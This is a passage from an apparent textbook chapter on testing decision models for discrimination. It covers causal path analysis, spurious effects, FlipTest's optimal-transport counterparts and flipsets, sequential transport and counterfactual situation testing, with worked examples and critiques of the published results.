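A more detailed graph could separate underpayment from the other causes of income. If the data recorded each person's underpayment, the tester could label it as a proxy and add the missing £4,000 back. This would make sense for a new employer that bases salaries on previous pay and would otherwise repeat the discrimination. But the borrower has to repay the loan from £26,000, so the lender has a better reason to use actual income. The right label therefore depends on the decision as well as the feature, and on whether lenders have a duty to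 make up for underpayment by employers.

Few data sets record underpayment. Labelling whole features is also coarser than judging individual paths. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that a full treatment would judge every path separately, but consider this tedious.

### Spurious effects

Part of a gap between groups may come from a common cause of the sensitive attribute and the outcome, rather than from any path that starts at the sensitive attribute. Suppose a region's history affects both the religion of the people born there and the quality of its schools. A lender that favours applicants from regions with good schools will refuse more members of one religion, even though changing a person's religion would not change their birthplace or the lender's decision. The path oracle would not flag region of birth, because it only follows arrows forward from the sensitive attribute.

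Plečko and Bareinboim include such effects in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, which they published in 2024. They sort the other columns into confounders, which share a link with the sensitive attribute but don't result from it, and mediators, which lie between the attribute and the outcome. The gap then has three parts: direct, indirect and spurious. The spurious part is what remains after subtracting the total causal effect:

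spurious effect = observed gap − total effect

Zhang and colleagues assume that nothing in the graph causes the sensitive attribute, which makes the spurious part of a gap zero. In the Broward County records, the racial gap in reoffending is 0.125. Treating age and sex as confounders, Binkytė and colleagues find a total effect of 0.050, which leaves 0.075 of the gap as spurious.

Plečko and Bareinboim treat spurious effects, like indirect ones, as a possible source of discrimination, and let the user exempt features that the decision-maker has good reason to use. Counting spurious effects makes the verdict depend less on the direction of an arrow. When Nagesh and colleagues replaced the expert's graph with FCI's, every feature except ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat) changed from a mediator to a confounder. A tester who counted only indirect effects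 would have stopped suspecting those features, even though the patients were the same.

### Whether sex is a separate cause

All these methods put sex or race in the graph as a cause of other things, such as occupation or address. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to this in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A causal graph assumes that we can change one arrow and leave the others intact. For this to work, sex would have to exist apart from its supposed effects and mean the same thing without them. But they argue that many of those effects, such as the work people expect women to do, are part of what sex means as a social status.

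In football, permission to handle the ball is part of what being a goalkeeper is, not an effect of being one. It would make no sense to ask how much of a goalkeeper's effect on the game remains after removing the effect of that permission. Similarly, if applying for certain courses is part of what it means socially to be a woman, we can't separate sex from course choice and measure each one's effect on admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest diagrams that show what makes up a social category instead of what it causes.

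Kilbertus and colleagues accept that interventions on race or gender are hard to define, and suggest intervening on proxies such as names instead. An experimenter can change the name on a job application, and a tester can change the sex column that a model reads. These changes can test for a direct effect on a decision, but they don't justify drawing an arrow from race to income in the causal graph.

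Another reply is that some path calculations still make sense without the causal claim. In the simple loan graph, a tester can report how much the second group's approval rate would change if its members had the first group's postcodes. This doesn't require saying that race caused anyone's address, but the tester can't call the result the effect of race.

### When a fair rule makes both groups worse off

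Suppose a college has 200 places and 300 applicants from each of two racial groups, and can see only each applicant's race and whether their test score is high or low. A third of each group would score high whatever their race, a third would score low whatever their race, and a third, because of unequal schools, would score high only if they belonged to the first group. So 200 applicants in the first group score high, but only 100 in the second.

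Counterfactual fairness requires each applicant to have the same chance of admission as they would have had in the other group. High scorers in the second group would also have scored high in the first, so high scorers must have the same chance in both groups. Low scorers in the first group would also have scored low in the second, so they must too. But half the low scorers in the second group would have scored high in the first, and the college can't tell which half. It must therefore give low scorers the average of the high scorers' chance and their own. This is possible only if the two chances are equal, so the college has to ignore the scores and hold a lottery.

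The lottery would admit about 100 people from each group, including 67 high scorers from the first and 33 from the second. The college could instead admit 100 high scorers from each group. If high scorers are more likely to graduate, both groups would then have more graduates.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that this kind of result is typical. For almost every distribution of applicants, in a precise mathematical sense, if a policy meets common causal definitions of fairness, there is another policy that everyone who values both academic preparation and diversity would prefer. Under one prominent definition, the college must admit every applicant with the same probability.

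Supporters of causal fairness can reply that a college should not penalize people for the schools they had to attend, even if more of them would graduate under another policy. They can also use causal effects to measure unfairness without requiring every effect to be zero. In the example, admitting 100 high scorers from each group passes a test of the average total effect, because both groups have the same admission rate. But it fails a test of the direct effect, because the college admits every high scorer from the second group and only half of those from the first. Treating test scores as a resolving variable would let the college admit people by score alone, but the college would then have to accept any effect the unequal schools had on the scores.

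## Matching people across groups with optimal transport

The matching oracle needs neither a causal graph nor a list of unjustified features. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, turned it into a method for testing models that make yes-or-no decisions. To test a hiring model for sex bias, for example, the tester takes these steps:

1. Collect the features of a set of women and a set of men.
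2. Choose a cost, which measures how different two people are.
3. Find the pairing of women with men that has the lowest average cost. Each woman's partner is her counterpart.
4. Run the model on every woman and her counterpart.
5. Collect the women whose decision differs from their counterpart's. These women are the flipset.
6. Rank the features by how much, and how consistently, the women in the flipset differ from their counterparts.

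The tester needs to see only the model's decisions, not its code.

### Finding the cheapest pairing

Step 3 is an optimal transport problem, which the French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed in 1781. If each group has n people, the optimal transport map f gives every woman x a different man f(x) and makes the average cost as small as possible:

average cost = (1/n) × Σ c(x, f(x))

Black and colleagues use the squared L1 distance as the cost. To calculate it, the tester adds up the differences between two people on every feature, ignoring signs, and squares the total:

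c(x, x′) = (|x₁ − x′₁| + |x₂ − x′₂| + …)²

The four women in the LTDD example work 30, 34, 38 and 42 hours a week, and the four men work 38, 42, 46 and 50. Suppose a model promotes anyone who works more than 40 hours. The table shows three ways to pair the women with the men.

| Pairs (woman–man) | Total cost | Promoted, but counterpart isn't | Not promoted, but counterpart is |
|---|---|---|---|
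| 30–38, 34–42, 38–46, 42–50 | 256 | Nobody | 34, 38 |
| 30–46, 34–50, 38–38, 42–42 | 512 | Nobody | 30, 34 |
| 30–42, 34–46, 38–50, 42–38 | 448 | 42 | 30, 34, 38 |

The first pairing has the smallest total distance between paired people. It matches them by rank, so the woman with the longest hours is paired with the man with the longest hours. Balakrishnan, Manole and Wasserman explain in *Statistical Inference for Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) that the same rule works for whole distributions with a single feature. A woman at the 75th percentile of women's hours is paired with a man at the 75th percentile of men's hours. With several features, people no longer have a single rank, and a computer has to search for the pairing with the smallest total distance.

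The people in each pair should be similar, because a difference in treatment means little if they have little in common. If an employer hires a man with 20 years of experience over a woman with none, most people would put that down to experience. *Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason, which is that similar people are more likely to belong to the same subgroup, such as people over 60. It proves that if a model gives similar scores to the members of each pair, the limit on the gap between men and women within a subgroup gets tighter as the paired people become more similar overall.

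### Flipsets and the transparency report

Write h(x) = 1 if the model says yes to person x and 0 if it says no, and G(x) for the person's counterpart. The flipset has two parts:

positive flipset F⁺ = people with h(x) = 1 and h(G(x)) = 0

negative flipset F⁻ = people with h(x) = 0 and h(G(x)) = 1

For hiring, the positive flipset contains women who did better than their counterparts, and the negative flipset contains those who did worse. For a model that predicts crime, "yes" means high risk, so the people in the positive flipset did worse.

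The tester can compare each flipset with the rest of its group to see which kinds of people it contains. Black and colleagues also compare the flipset with its counterparts, in what they call a transparency report. For each feature, it gives two numbers:

mean difference = (1/|F|) × Σ (x − G(x))

mean sign = (1/|F|) × Σ sign(x − G(x))

Here, |F| is the number of people in the flipset, and the sums run over those people. The sign is 1 if a person's value is higher than their counterpart's, −1 if it is lower and 0 if the two are equal. The report ranks the features twice, once by the absolute value of the mean difference and once by the absolute value of the mean sign. In the optimal pairing above, the women who work 34 and 38 hours each work 8 hours less than their counterparts, so the mean difference is −8 and the mean sign is −1.

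Chen and colleagues write that this analysis determined which features contributed to the inconsistent decisions. Black and colleagues say only that the top-ranked features are candidates for further investigation, because a feature can rank highly just by being correlated with one that the model uses.

### The net size is the parity gap

The two flipsets in the table have different sizes, but the positive one is always two people smaller than the negative one. This is because the model promotes one woman and three men. Let B be the number of pairs in which the model says yes to both people. Then:

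|F⁺| = (women with a yes) − B

|F⁻| = (men with a yes) − B

The second line holds because each man is the counterpart of exactly one woman. Subtracting it from the first line gives |F⁺| − |F⁻| = (women with a yes) − (men with a yes).

Black and colleagues state a narrower version, that the two flipsets have the same size if and only if the model gives a positive prediction to equal numbers of people in both groups. De Lara, González-Sanz and Loubes (2021), in *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications*, prove the general version for whole distributions, using shares of each group instead of counts. Neither proof depends on the transport cost, so the result would be the same if the tester paired people at random.

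The difference between the flipsets' sizes therefore gives no information beyond statistical parity, which a tester can check without pairing anyone. Only the total number of flips, who flips, and the ranking of features can add something new.

The size of the flipset depends heavily on the pairing. If a model hires 30% of women and 27% of men, the flipset can contain anything from 3% of the women, when every hired man is paired with a hired woman, to 57%, when none is. Random pairing would give about 41%. Kim and colleagues prove that if a model's scores have the same distribution in both groups, there is always a map that gives both members of every pair the same score. With that map, the flipset would be empty.

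A tester can also pair only people with the same true outcome, such as women and men who would do the job well. The net size then measures the gap in true positive rates, by the same proof. If the tester also does this for people who would do the job badly, the two tests together check for equalized odds.

### Replacing the exact map with a neural network

Black and colleagues don't use the exact map in their main experiments. The standard algorithms for finding it take time proportional to the cube of the number of people, so they take eight times as long when the sample doubles. The exact map also covers only the people in the sample, so a new applicant has no counterpart.

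Their third reason is that the exact map is unstable. They drew two samples of 500 people from the same bell-shaped distribution, so the correct map would leave everyone's features unchanged. They then kept one person fixed, redrew the others 100 times and recorded that person's counterpart each time. The counterpart varied much more with the exact map than with a neural network. When the fixed person was above average on every feature, the exact map also tended to give them a counterpart closer to the average, and this got worse as the number of features grew. The exact map can only match people to others in the sample, and few of those are unusual in every respect.

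Balakrishnan and colleagues show that, with five or more features, the upper bound on the exact map's average squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/d), where n is the number of people and d is the number of features. With eight features, halving that bound takes 16 times as many people.

The replacement is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One of them, the generator, turns each woman's features into those of an invented man. The other, the discriminator D, learns to give high scores to invented men and low scores to real ones. The generator tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

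(1/n) × Σ D(G(x)) + (λ/n) × Σ c(x, G(x))

The first part rewards the generator for producing realistic men, and the second for keeping them close to the women they came from. λ sets the balance between them. If the generated men matched the real men exactly, the first part would be the same for every such generator, so the best one would be the optimal transport map, which keeps the men closest on average to the women they came from.

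The exact map matches each person to a real person, so the tester never has to run the model on an unrealistic combination of features, such as a female husband. In practice, the match is approximate, and a network generates counterparts whose realism depends on the quality of the network.

The stability test was also fairly easy for the network, because the right answer was to leave everyone where they were, and the second part of its objective rewards that. *Optimal transport mapping via input convex neural networks* (2019) shows a separate problem. Even with the same data, ordinary GANs of this type learn arbitrary maps that change with the random numbers used to start training. The cost term in FlipTest should reduce this problem, but Black and colleagues list only one random seed for each data set, so their flipset counts don't show how much the results would change if they trained the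 network again.

Later work has weakened the case for a GAN. *Hierarchical Refinement* (Halmos, Gold and colleagues, 2025) found one-to-one pairings for more than a million points, with a running time that grows only slightly faster than the number of points. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) describes a simple way to match new people, which is to give each one the counterpart of the most similar person in the sample. De Lara and colleagues instead extend the exact map smoothly to new people, and prove that under mild conditions their version approaches the true map as the sample grows, a guarantee the GAN lacks. Neither method makes the exact map stable in a small sample.

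Other neural networks designed for optimal transport have problems too. *Do Neural Optimal Transport Solvers Work?* (2021) found many of them "notably imprecise". *Overcoming Fake Solutions in Semi-Dual Neural Optimal Transport* (Choi, Choi and Kwon, 2025) reports that a widely used type often learns maps that don't turn one distribution into the other, and proposes a fix. *Rate-Optimal Noise Annealing in Semi-Dual Neural Optimal Transport* (2026) still calls this a fundamental limitation of that type.

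### How many flips are noise

To find out how many flips come from errors in the map, Black and colleagues built a case where there should be almost no flips. They drew 10,000 people from each of two groups and gave them six features. The model could use only the first three, which had the same distribution in both groups. They trained it on random labels, which made the boundary between yes and no very irregular, so even a small error in a counterpart's features could change the decision.

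The GAN still produced some flips. Of about 5,300 people who got a yes from the model, 167 had a counterpart who got a no. Of about 4,700 who got a no, 148 had a counterpart who got a yes. The paper's main text describes each flipset as about 3% of the data, but according to the counts in its appendix, each is about 3% of the people who got that decision. Together, the two flipsets contain about 3% of the whole group.

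### A crime model with a planted bias

The first case study uses Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored people with arrest records on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as a victim or an attacker. Earlier work had found no significant bias in models trained on this data, so Black and colleagues planted some. Their model marks a person as high risk if

−53 × age + 25 × narcotics arrests > 65

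where both features are in standard deviations from the average. Narcotics arrests are correlated with race (r = 0.12), and are arguably a worse guide to violence than past arrests for violent offences.

The model marked 3,683 of 41,560 Black subjects as high risk. Of these, 1,290 had white counterparts whom it marked as low risk. Only 4 of the 37,877 Black subjects marked as low risk had a high-risk counterpart. The 1,290 were younger than Black subjects in general and had more narcotics arrests, but were similar in gang affiliation, which the model does not use. Narcotics arrests came first in both of the transparency report's rankings. Age has about twice the weight of narcotics arrests in the model, but the report ranks features by how much people differ from their counterparts, not by weight.

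The flipset's size adds almost no information here, because the total of 1,294 flips is nearly the same as the net of 1,286, which a tester could have estimated by comparing the groups' high-risk rates. The total is also only 3.1% of all Black subjects, about the same share as in the noise test. The flipset differs from noise because nearly all its flips go in one direction.

The net size must equal the parity gap, so it can be used to check the map. The net of 1,286 implies that the high-risk rate is 3.1 percentage points higher for Black subjects than for white subjects. Black and colleagues also trained a GAN to map white subjects to Black subjects. It produced 815 flips one way and 3 the other among 16,465 white subjects, which implies a gap of 4.9 points. The model has only one gap, so at least one of the maps must be inaccurate.

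They then repeated the test separately for people above and below a cut-off on the original list's risk score, which they treated as the truth. Below the cut-off, 499 of the 5,002 Black subjects marked as high risk had a low-risk counterpart, and there were no flips the other way. Narcotics arrests again came first in both rankings.

Above the cut-off, 216 of 1,568 Black subjects marked as high risk flipped, as did 102 of 3,767 marked as low risk. The 102 were older than their counterparts. The white subjects above the cut-off were all quite young, so the map had to pair some older Black subjects with them. The counts of people marked as high risk are hard to reconcile with the first test, because 5,002 and 1,568 add up to 6,570, not 3,683.

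The GANs for people above the cut-off give conflicting results about which group the model treats worse. The map from Black to white subjects implies that the model marks Black subjects as high risk more often. The reverse map implies the opposite, with 190 flips in one direction and none in the other. Black and colleagues didn't expect a good map here, because they had only 659 white subjects to train on. A tester could settle the question by counting how many people in each group the model marks as high risk.

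### A hiring model that nearly meets parity

The second case study shows more clearly what pairing can add. It uses invented data with two features, work experience and hair length, both related to sex. The model is trained to equalise hiring rates between men and women. It does so partly by rewarding long hair, which helps women on average but harms women with short hair.

In a test set of 10,000 men and 10,000 women, the model hired 27% of the men and 30% of the women, a small gap in women's favour. Hiring rates alone don't show that the model rejected 715 women whose counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 women whose counterparts it rejected. These two groups make up 19% of the women, about six times the share in the noise test.

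The net of 500 women is 5% of the group, which is more than the three-point gap in hiring rates, even allowing for rounding. An exact map would have given a net of about 300, so the men generated by the GAN must have been hired at a lower rate than the real ones, about 25% instead of 27%. This error of 200 is small next to 1,930 flips, although errors in opposite directions would cancel out in the net. The reverse map was more accurate, with flipsets of 1,075 and 774 and a net of 301 in women's favour. (The paper's appendix swaps the positive and negative flipsets for this experiment.)

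The 715 disadvantaged women tended to have shorter hair and more work experience than other women, but slightly longer hair and much less experience than their male counterparts. The comparison with other women suggests that, among women, the model penalizes short hair, and the comparison with men suggests that these women did worse than their counterparts because they had less experience.

The model's weights support the second explanation. Hair length has a weight of 1.4 and experience has a weight of 1.2, with both features measured in standard deviations.

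| Flipset | Experience compared with counterparts | Hair length compared with counterparts | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 715 disadvantaged women | 1.3 lower | 0.5 higher | −1.56 + 0.70 = −0.86 |
| 1,215 advantaged women | 0.6 lower | 1.6 higher | −0.72 + 2.24 = +1.52 |

Having less experience hurt the disadvantaged women more than their longer hair helped them, and the reverse was true for the advantaged women. An employer can usually defend hiring on experience but not on hair length. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that this apparently fair model may discriminate against some men.

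### When the top feature is one the model ignores

In a second version of the Chicago experiment, the planted bias used age, narcotics arrests and two more features, the number of times a person had been the victim of a shooting and of an assault. Of the 3,683 Black subjects marked as high risk, 1,968 flipped, and nobody flipped the other way. The report ranked narcotics arrests and the two victim features highest by mean difference. But the trend in a person's recent criminal activity, which had no weight in the model, differed most consistently.

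The GAN may have caused part of this difference. Black and colleagues compared the distribution of each feature among the invented white subjects with its distribution among the real ones. The trend matched worst. The shares of invented and real people below the same trend value differed by as much as 14 percentage points, compared with about 5 for age, the next worst feature. If the GAN generally gives invented people the wrong trend, their trend will differ from the real Black subjects' trend whether or not the model uses that feature.

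Even a perfect map can also be misleading. De Lara and colleagues give an example with two features, each with a standard deviation of 1. One group averages −2 on the first feature and −1 on the second, and the other averages 2 and 1. The model uses only the second feature and gives a positive decision if it is above zero.

The optimal transport map adds 4 to everyone's first feature and 2 to their second. People in the first group flip if their second feature is between −2 and 0. Each differs from their counterpart by −4 on the first feature and −2 on the second, so the report ranks the first feature higher by mean difference, even though the model doesn't use it.

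De Lara and colleagues propose subtracting a reference vector, the average difference between everyone in the group and their counterparts. In their example, this leaves zero for both features. The tester learns that the ranking came from the difference between the groups, but still doesn't know which feature the model uses. In the hiring test, the contrast between the two flipsets would remain, because the tester would subtract the same vector from both. Relative to their counterparts, the disadvantaged women would still be 1.1 standard deviations lower than the advantaged women on hair length and 0.7 lower on experience.

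To identify the feature in the two-feature example, the tester could randomise one column at a time, as described earlier. Black and colleagues recommend this method for following up a transparency report.

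## What a difference between matched people shows

FlipTest is meant to test whether a model would have treated someone differently if they had belonged to another group. It compares them with a counterpart from that group who is similar by some measure of distance. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, applied optimal transport to the heights and weights of 247 men and 260 women. A man who was 190 cm tall and weighed 80 kg was matched with a woman who was 177 cm tall and weighed 59 kg. She is about as tall for a woman as he is for a man, but the calculation uses no causal information, so it can't show whether he would have had her body if he had been born female.

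### When transport gives the causal answer

De Lara and colleagues prove that transport can sometimes recover causal counterparts anyway. The cost has to be the squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between two people's features. Transport then gives everyone the same counterpart as the true causal model if five conditions hold:

1. The causal graph has no loops.
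2. No feature causes the sensitive attribute, and no hidden cause links the two.
3. A person's group and features are enough to work out their background qualities, which the earlier equations called U.
4. The features vary continuously and have finite variances.
5. The rule that turns each person into their causal counterpart is the gradient of a convex function.

With one feature, the fifth condition means that people keep their order. If one woman works longer hours than another, she would also have worked at least as long as the other if both had been men. With several features, the influences between features must also be equal in both directions. If a woman's experience affects her counterpart's salary, her salary must affect her counterpart's experience at the same rate.

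Linear additive models meet the third and fifth conditions. In these models, each feature is a weighted sum of the sensitive attribute and other features, plus a background term. In the earlier example, hours = 36 + 8 × sex + U, every woman's causal counterpart works eight hours more than she does, and pairing women and men by rank gives the same result. With more features, each feature still shifts by the same amount for everyone, so a tester who knew that the model was linear and additive could find the counterparts from the groups' averages, without a graph.

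A tester can't confirm all these conditions from the data. The records could look the same if the women who work the longest hours would have worked the shortest hours as men. Transport would still pair people by rank, giving nearly everyone the wrong counterpart. The fourth condition also excludes columns such as marital status, which most real data sets contain.

De Lara and colleagues give a case that breaks only the fifth condition. Changing the sensitive attribute from female to male keeps the first feature the same and adds its square to the second. Take two women with features (2, 0) and (1, 1). As men, they would have had (2, 4) and (1, 2). The squared distances to these causal counterparts are 16 and 1, for a total of 17. If the women swap counterparts, the squared distances are 5 and 10, for a total of 15. Transport therefore matches each woman with the other's counterpart, because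 that total is smaller.

Suppose a model accepts anyone whose first feature is above 1.5. It gives each woman the same result she would have received as a man. But with the swapped counterparts, both women are in the flipset, and both differ from their counterparts on the first feature. A tester could therefore blame that feature, even though sex doesn't affect it.

### The law-school comparison

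Black and colleagues compared causal and transported counterparts on records of American law students. The causal counterparts came from a model by Kusner and colleagues, in which race, sex and a hidden quality called knowledge affect undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT, the law-school admission test. They inferred each Black applicant's knowledge, changed the applicant's race and generated new grades and a new score. The transported counterparts came from a GAN. The classifier they tested used race, sex, grades and LSAT score to predict whether a student would finish in the top half of the class.

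The negative flipset contained 811 Black applicants with the causal counterparts and 835 with the GAN. Both positive flipsets were empty. Black and colleagues conclude that FlipTest can give "nearly identical results" to a causal model without needing one.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier predicted that no Black applicant would finish in the top half. Every white counterpart with a favourable prediction therefore produces a flip, and we could shuffle the counterparts among the applicants at random and still get 811 and 835. The comparison shows that the two methods produced similar numbers of counterparts with favourable predictions, but not that they agree on which counterpart belongs to which applicant.

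Both methods may have produced too many white counterparts whom the classifier favours. Black and colleagues trained the GAN on 1,008 Black and 14,649 white applicants. If their counts cover these same people, the classifier favoured 80% of the causal counterparts and 83% of the transported ones. When they mapped white applicants to Black counterparts instead, 8,943 white applicants (61%) lost a favourable prediction. The share of real white applicants the classifier favours is probably close to 61%, since it favours hardly anyone it takes to be Black.

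With both methods, LSAT scores differed more than grades between the flipset and its counterparts, but the sizes of the differences varied by method. The LSAT difference was 1.88 standard deviations with causal counterparts and 1.43 with transported ones, while the grade difference was 0.96 and 0.79, respectively.

This data set also suits transport unusually well. It has only two features that differ much between the groups. De Lara and colleagues got fairly similar counterparts from transport and from a linear additive model of the same students, as their theorem would suggest, although the linear model gave some students a grade average above the maximum of 4.0. A data set with many related columns and categories would be a harder test.

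### Equal arrests or equal rank

Even with a perfect map, the tester must still choose whom to compare. Black and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical crime model that uses only the number of prior arrests. It labels people with no arrests low risk and people with two or more high risk, and gives people with exactly one arrest either label at random with equal probability. The share of people with k arrests is (1/4) × (3/4)^k in the first group and (1/2)^(k+1) in the second, so 25% of the first group and 50% of the second have no arrests.

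They ran FlipTest and an earlier tool called FairTest on 10,000 people from each group. FairTest splits people into subgroups by their features and looks for ones where the model's output correlates strongly with the sensitive attribute. It found a correlation between 0.25 and 0.29 overall, but a weaker one in every subgroup it tried. We should expect weaker correlations within subgroups, because the model treats people with the same number of arrests the same way, whichever group they belong to.

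FlipTest compares people with equal rank within their groups. The table shows who gets paired with whom, calculated from the two distributions.

| Rank within the group | Arrests in the first group | Arrests in the second group | Model's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | 0 | 0 | Both low risk |
| 25% to 44% | 1 | 0 | Coin toss, low risk |
| 44% to 50% | 2 | 0 | High risk, low risk |
| 50% to 75% | 2 to 4 | 1 | High risk, coin toss |
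| Highest 25% | 4 or more | 2 or more | Both high risk |

Someone with one arrest in the first group has a counterpart in the second with none. Black and colleagues reverse the groups when they write that people with one arrest in the first group correspond to people with two to four in the second.

They found 2,572 people in the first group whom the model marked as high risk and whose counterparts it marked as low risk. They found nobody in the opposite position because, as the table shows, nobody in the first group has fewer arrests than their counterpart. An exact map would give about 2,812 such people instead of 2,572, because the model marks 65.6% of the first group and 37.5% of the second as high risk. The transported counterparts were therefore slightly off, but the direction of the difference is right.

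The two tools examined the same decisions, but one finds no bias among comparable people and the other finds thousands of flips, because they use different definitions of "comparable". If arrests reflect conduct equally well in both groups, a person with three arrests should be compared with someone in the other group who also has three. If the police arrest members of the first group more often for the same conduct, three arrests in that group may reflect the same conduct as one arrest in the other.

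Comparing people by rank treats the entire difference in arrests between the groups as something to correct for, which is a stronger assumption than that some arrests are unfair. If unequal policing explained only half of the difference, the right comparison would lie somewhere between equal arrests and equal rank, and neither tool would make that comparison.

Black and colleagues accept that the choice depends on the setting and say FairTest is better suited to features that can justify a difference in decisions. They saw the same contrast in their Chicago model with the planted bias. FairTest reported bias against Black subjects overall, but only one of the subgroups it listed was defined partly by narcotics arrests, the feature that carried the bias.

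### Units and distances

Which people count as similar also depends on the units. Suppose an employer hires anyone with a test score above 55, and has these four applicants:

| Applicant | Experience | Test score | Hired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 years | 60 | Yes |
| Beth | 4 years | 50 | No |
| Carl | 2 years | 50 | No |
| Dan | 4 years | 60 | Yes |

We can pair each woman with the man who has the same score (Anna with Dan, and Beth with Carl) or with the man who has the same experience (Anna with Carl, and Beth with Dan). The squared differences, measured in years and points, sum to 2² + 2² = 8 if we pair by score and 10² + 10² = 200 if we pair by experience. Transport minimizes this sum, so it pairs by score, and the flipset is empty.

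If the tester records experience in months, pairing by score gives a total squared distance of 24² + 24² = 1,152. Transport therefore pairs people by experience instead, which puts both women in the flipset, one in each direction, even though nobody's experience, score or decision has changed.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but it doesn't determine who is similar. In this example, the two pairings then have exactly the same total distance. Black and colleagues standardised the features in their Chicago and hiring tests but not in the law-school test, so one LSAT point there counts as much as one point of grade average, even though the LSAT has a much wider range.

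The formula for distance matters too. The theorem by De Lara and colleagues covers the squared Euclidean distance, whereas FlipTest uses the squared L1 distance. In a linear additive model, the causal pairing also minimizes the total squared L1 distance, but other pairings can tie with it.

Suppose one woman has no experience and one certificate, and another has one year of experience and no certificates. As men, each would have had one more year and one more certificate. Pairing each woman with the man she would have been gives a total of 2² + 2² = 8 under FlipTest's cost function, and swapping the two men also gives 8. Under the squared Euclidean distance, the first pairing gives 4 and the swap gives 8. Depending on how FlipTest breaks the tie, the first woman has either one year and one certificate less than her counterpart, or two years less and the same number of certificates.

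Black and colleagues say there are no easy answers about who is similar, and chose their cost function because it gave reliable results. De Lara and colleagues also have no numerical rule for choosing a pairing. They warn that a company could pick one that makes a discriminatory model look fair, and say whoever chooses the pairing must be able to justify it. At a minimum, a tester can change the units and the distance measure and check whether the same people remain in the flipset.

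### Following a causal graph

*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) combines transport with a causal graph. Its method, sequential transport, changes the features one at a time, with causes before effects. If education affects income, the method first gives a woman the education of a man whose education ranks as high among men as hers does among women. It then finds her income rank among women with education similar to hers, and gives her the income at that rank among men with her newly assigned education.

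Each step uses one feature, so the method doesn't need an overall distance between people that weighs years against pounds. But it needs the graph. In a simulation with two features, Fernandes Machado and colleagues took a person with a score of 18.24% and calculated the counterpart's score under two graphs. They then split the increase into steps, in percentage points.

| What changes | First feature affects second | Second feature affects first |
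|---|---|---|
| Group alone | −10.66 | −10.66 |
| First feature | +15.63 | +34.24 |
| Second feature | +38.18 | +14.51 |
| Total | +43.15 | +38.09 |

(Their printed formula for the score would make the first step positive, so they seem to have calculated these figures with the opposite sign for group.)

The totals are fairly close under the two graphs, but the two features' shares are nearly reversed. A tester looking for a biased feature would mainly suspect the second feature under one graph and the first under the other. Some of the reversal comes from the order in which the steps change the features, which also depends on the graph. In another simulation, where the two features were unrelated within each group, adding a false arrow in either direction barely changed the counterparts.

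On real data, Fernandes Machado and colleagues compared their method with ordinary transport and with Fairadapt, an earlier method that also follows a causal graph. The table shows how much the group's average score rises when its members are replaced by their counterparts. The models use the sensitive attribute as an input.

| Data and group | Ordinary transport | Fairadapt | Sequential transport |
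|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, Black students | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Adult, women | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Broward County, non-white defendants | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The methods' results match closely on the law-school data but not on the other two datasets. In the Broward County records, where the score is the predicted chance of reoffending, ordinary transport implies that non-white defendants would have received lower scores if they had been white, while sequential transport implies slightly higher ones. Fairadapt and sequential transport also give different results, although they use the same graphs.

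These differences can't come from who is matched with whom. If a method's invented men, as a group, have the same features as the real men, their average score is the same too, whichever woman each is matched with. The increase then equals the gap between the groups' average scores, for the same reason that the net size of a flipset equals the parity gap. At most one of the three figures for Adult can equal that gap, so at least two of the methods invented men who differ as a group from the real ones.

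Fernandes Machado and colleagues assume that nothing causes the sensitive attribute. Under that assumption, a causal method should also produce counterparts that match the real men as a group. If they don't, either the graph doesn't fit the data or the estimates are poor. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates become less reliable when a feature has many causes. For a categorical feature such as occupation, their method draws a category at random from predicted probabilities, which adds noise to any one person's counterpart.

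### Comparing groups of neighbours

A single counterpart is weak evidence in a dispute about one person. Situation testing, which began as a legal tool, uses more people. In its data-mining version, the tester takes a woman who complains of discrimination, finds the k women and k men most similar to her, and compares the two groups' refusal rates. To choose the men, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, use a causal model to work out what her features would have been if she were a man, and then find the k real men most similar to that counterpart.

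If the bank refuses a share p of the women and a share q of the men, the test calculates

lower limit = (p − q) − 1.645 × √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / k]

The woman counts as a case if p is higher than q, and as a statistically significant case if the lower limit is above zero.

Alvarez and Ruggieri tried this on 5,000 invented loan applicants, of whom 1,712 were women. The bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000. It ignores sex, but in the data being a woman lowers both salary and balance. The paper gives acceptance rates of 13.5% for women and 40% for men. These add up to the overall rate of 53.5%, so they must be shares of all applicants, which means the bank approved about 39% of the women and 61% of the men.

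| Method | Cases with k = 15 | Cases with k = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation testing | 55 | 204 |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 | 534 |

With 15 neighbours, 44 of the ordinary cases and 272 of the counterfactual ones were significant. Alvarez and Ruggieri consider the larger number an advantage of their method.

The bank treats men and women with identical finances identically, so ordinary situation testing should find no cases of discrimination. The 55 cases it does find come from imperfect matches near the cut-off, where the men earned $96,182 on average and the women $94,372. When k rises to 250, the groups include less similar people, and the number of cases nearly quadruples.

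In the cases that only the counterfactual version found, the bank refused 92% of the women and 99% of the men with similar finances, but only 5% of the men similar to the women's causal counterparts. Those men earned about $97,000 on average, compared with $86,000 for the women. A bank might well reply that it approved these men because they had more money. Using this test effectively means rejecting the women's lower salaries as a defence, which is the same choice as comparing arrests by rank.

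Alvarez and Ruggieri also compared each woman with her counterpart. The bank refused 376 women whose counterparts it would have approved, or 22% of the women. That percentage is almost exactly the gap in approval rates. In their causal model, no woman would have been poorer as a man, so the bank never approved a woman whose counterpart it would have refused, and the number of women refused this way only repeats the gap.

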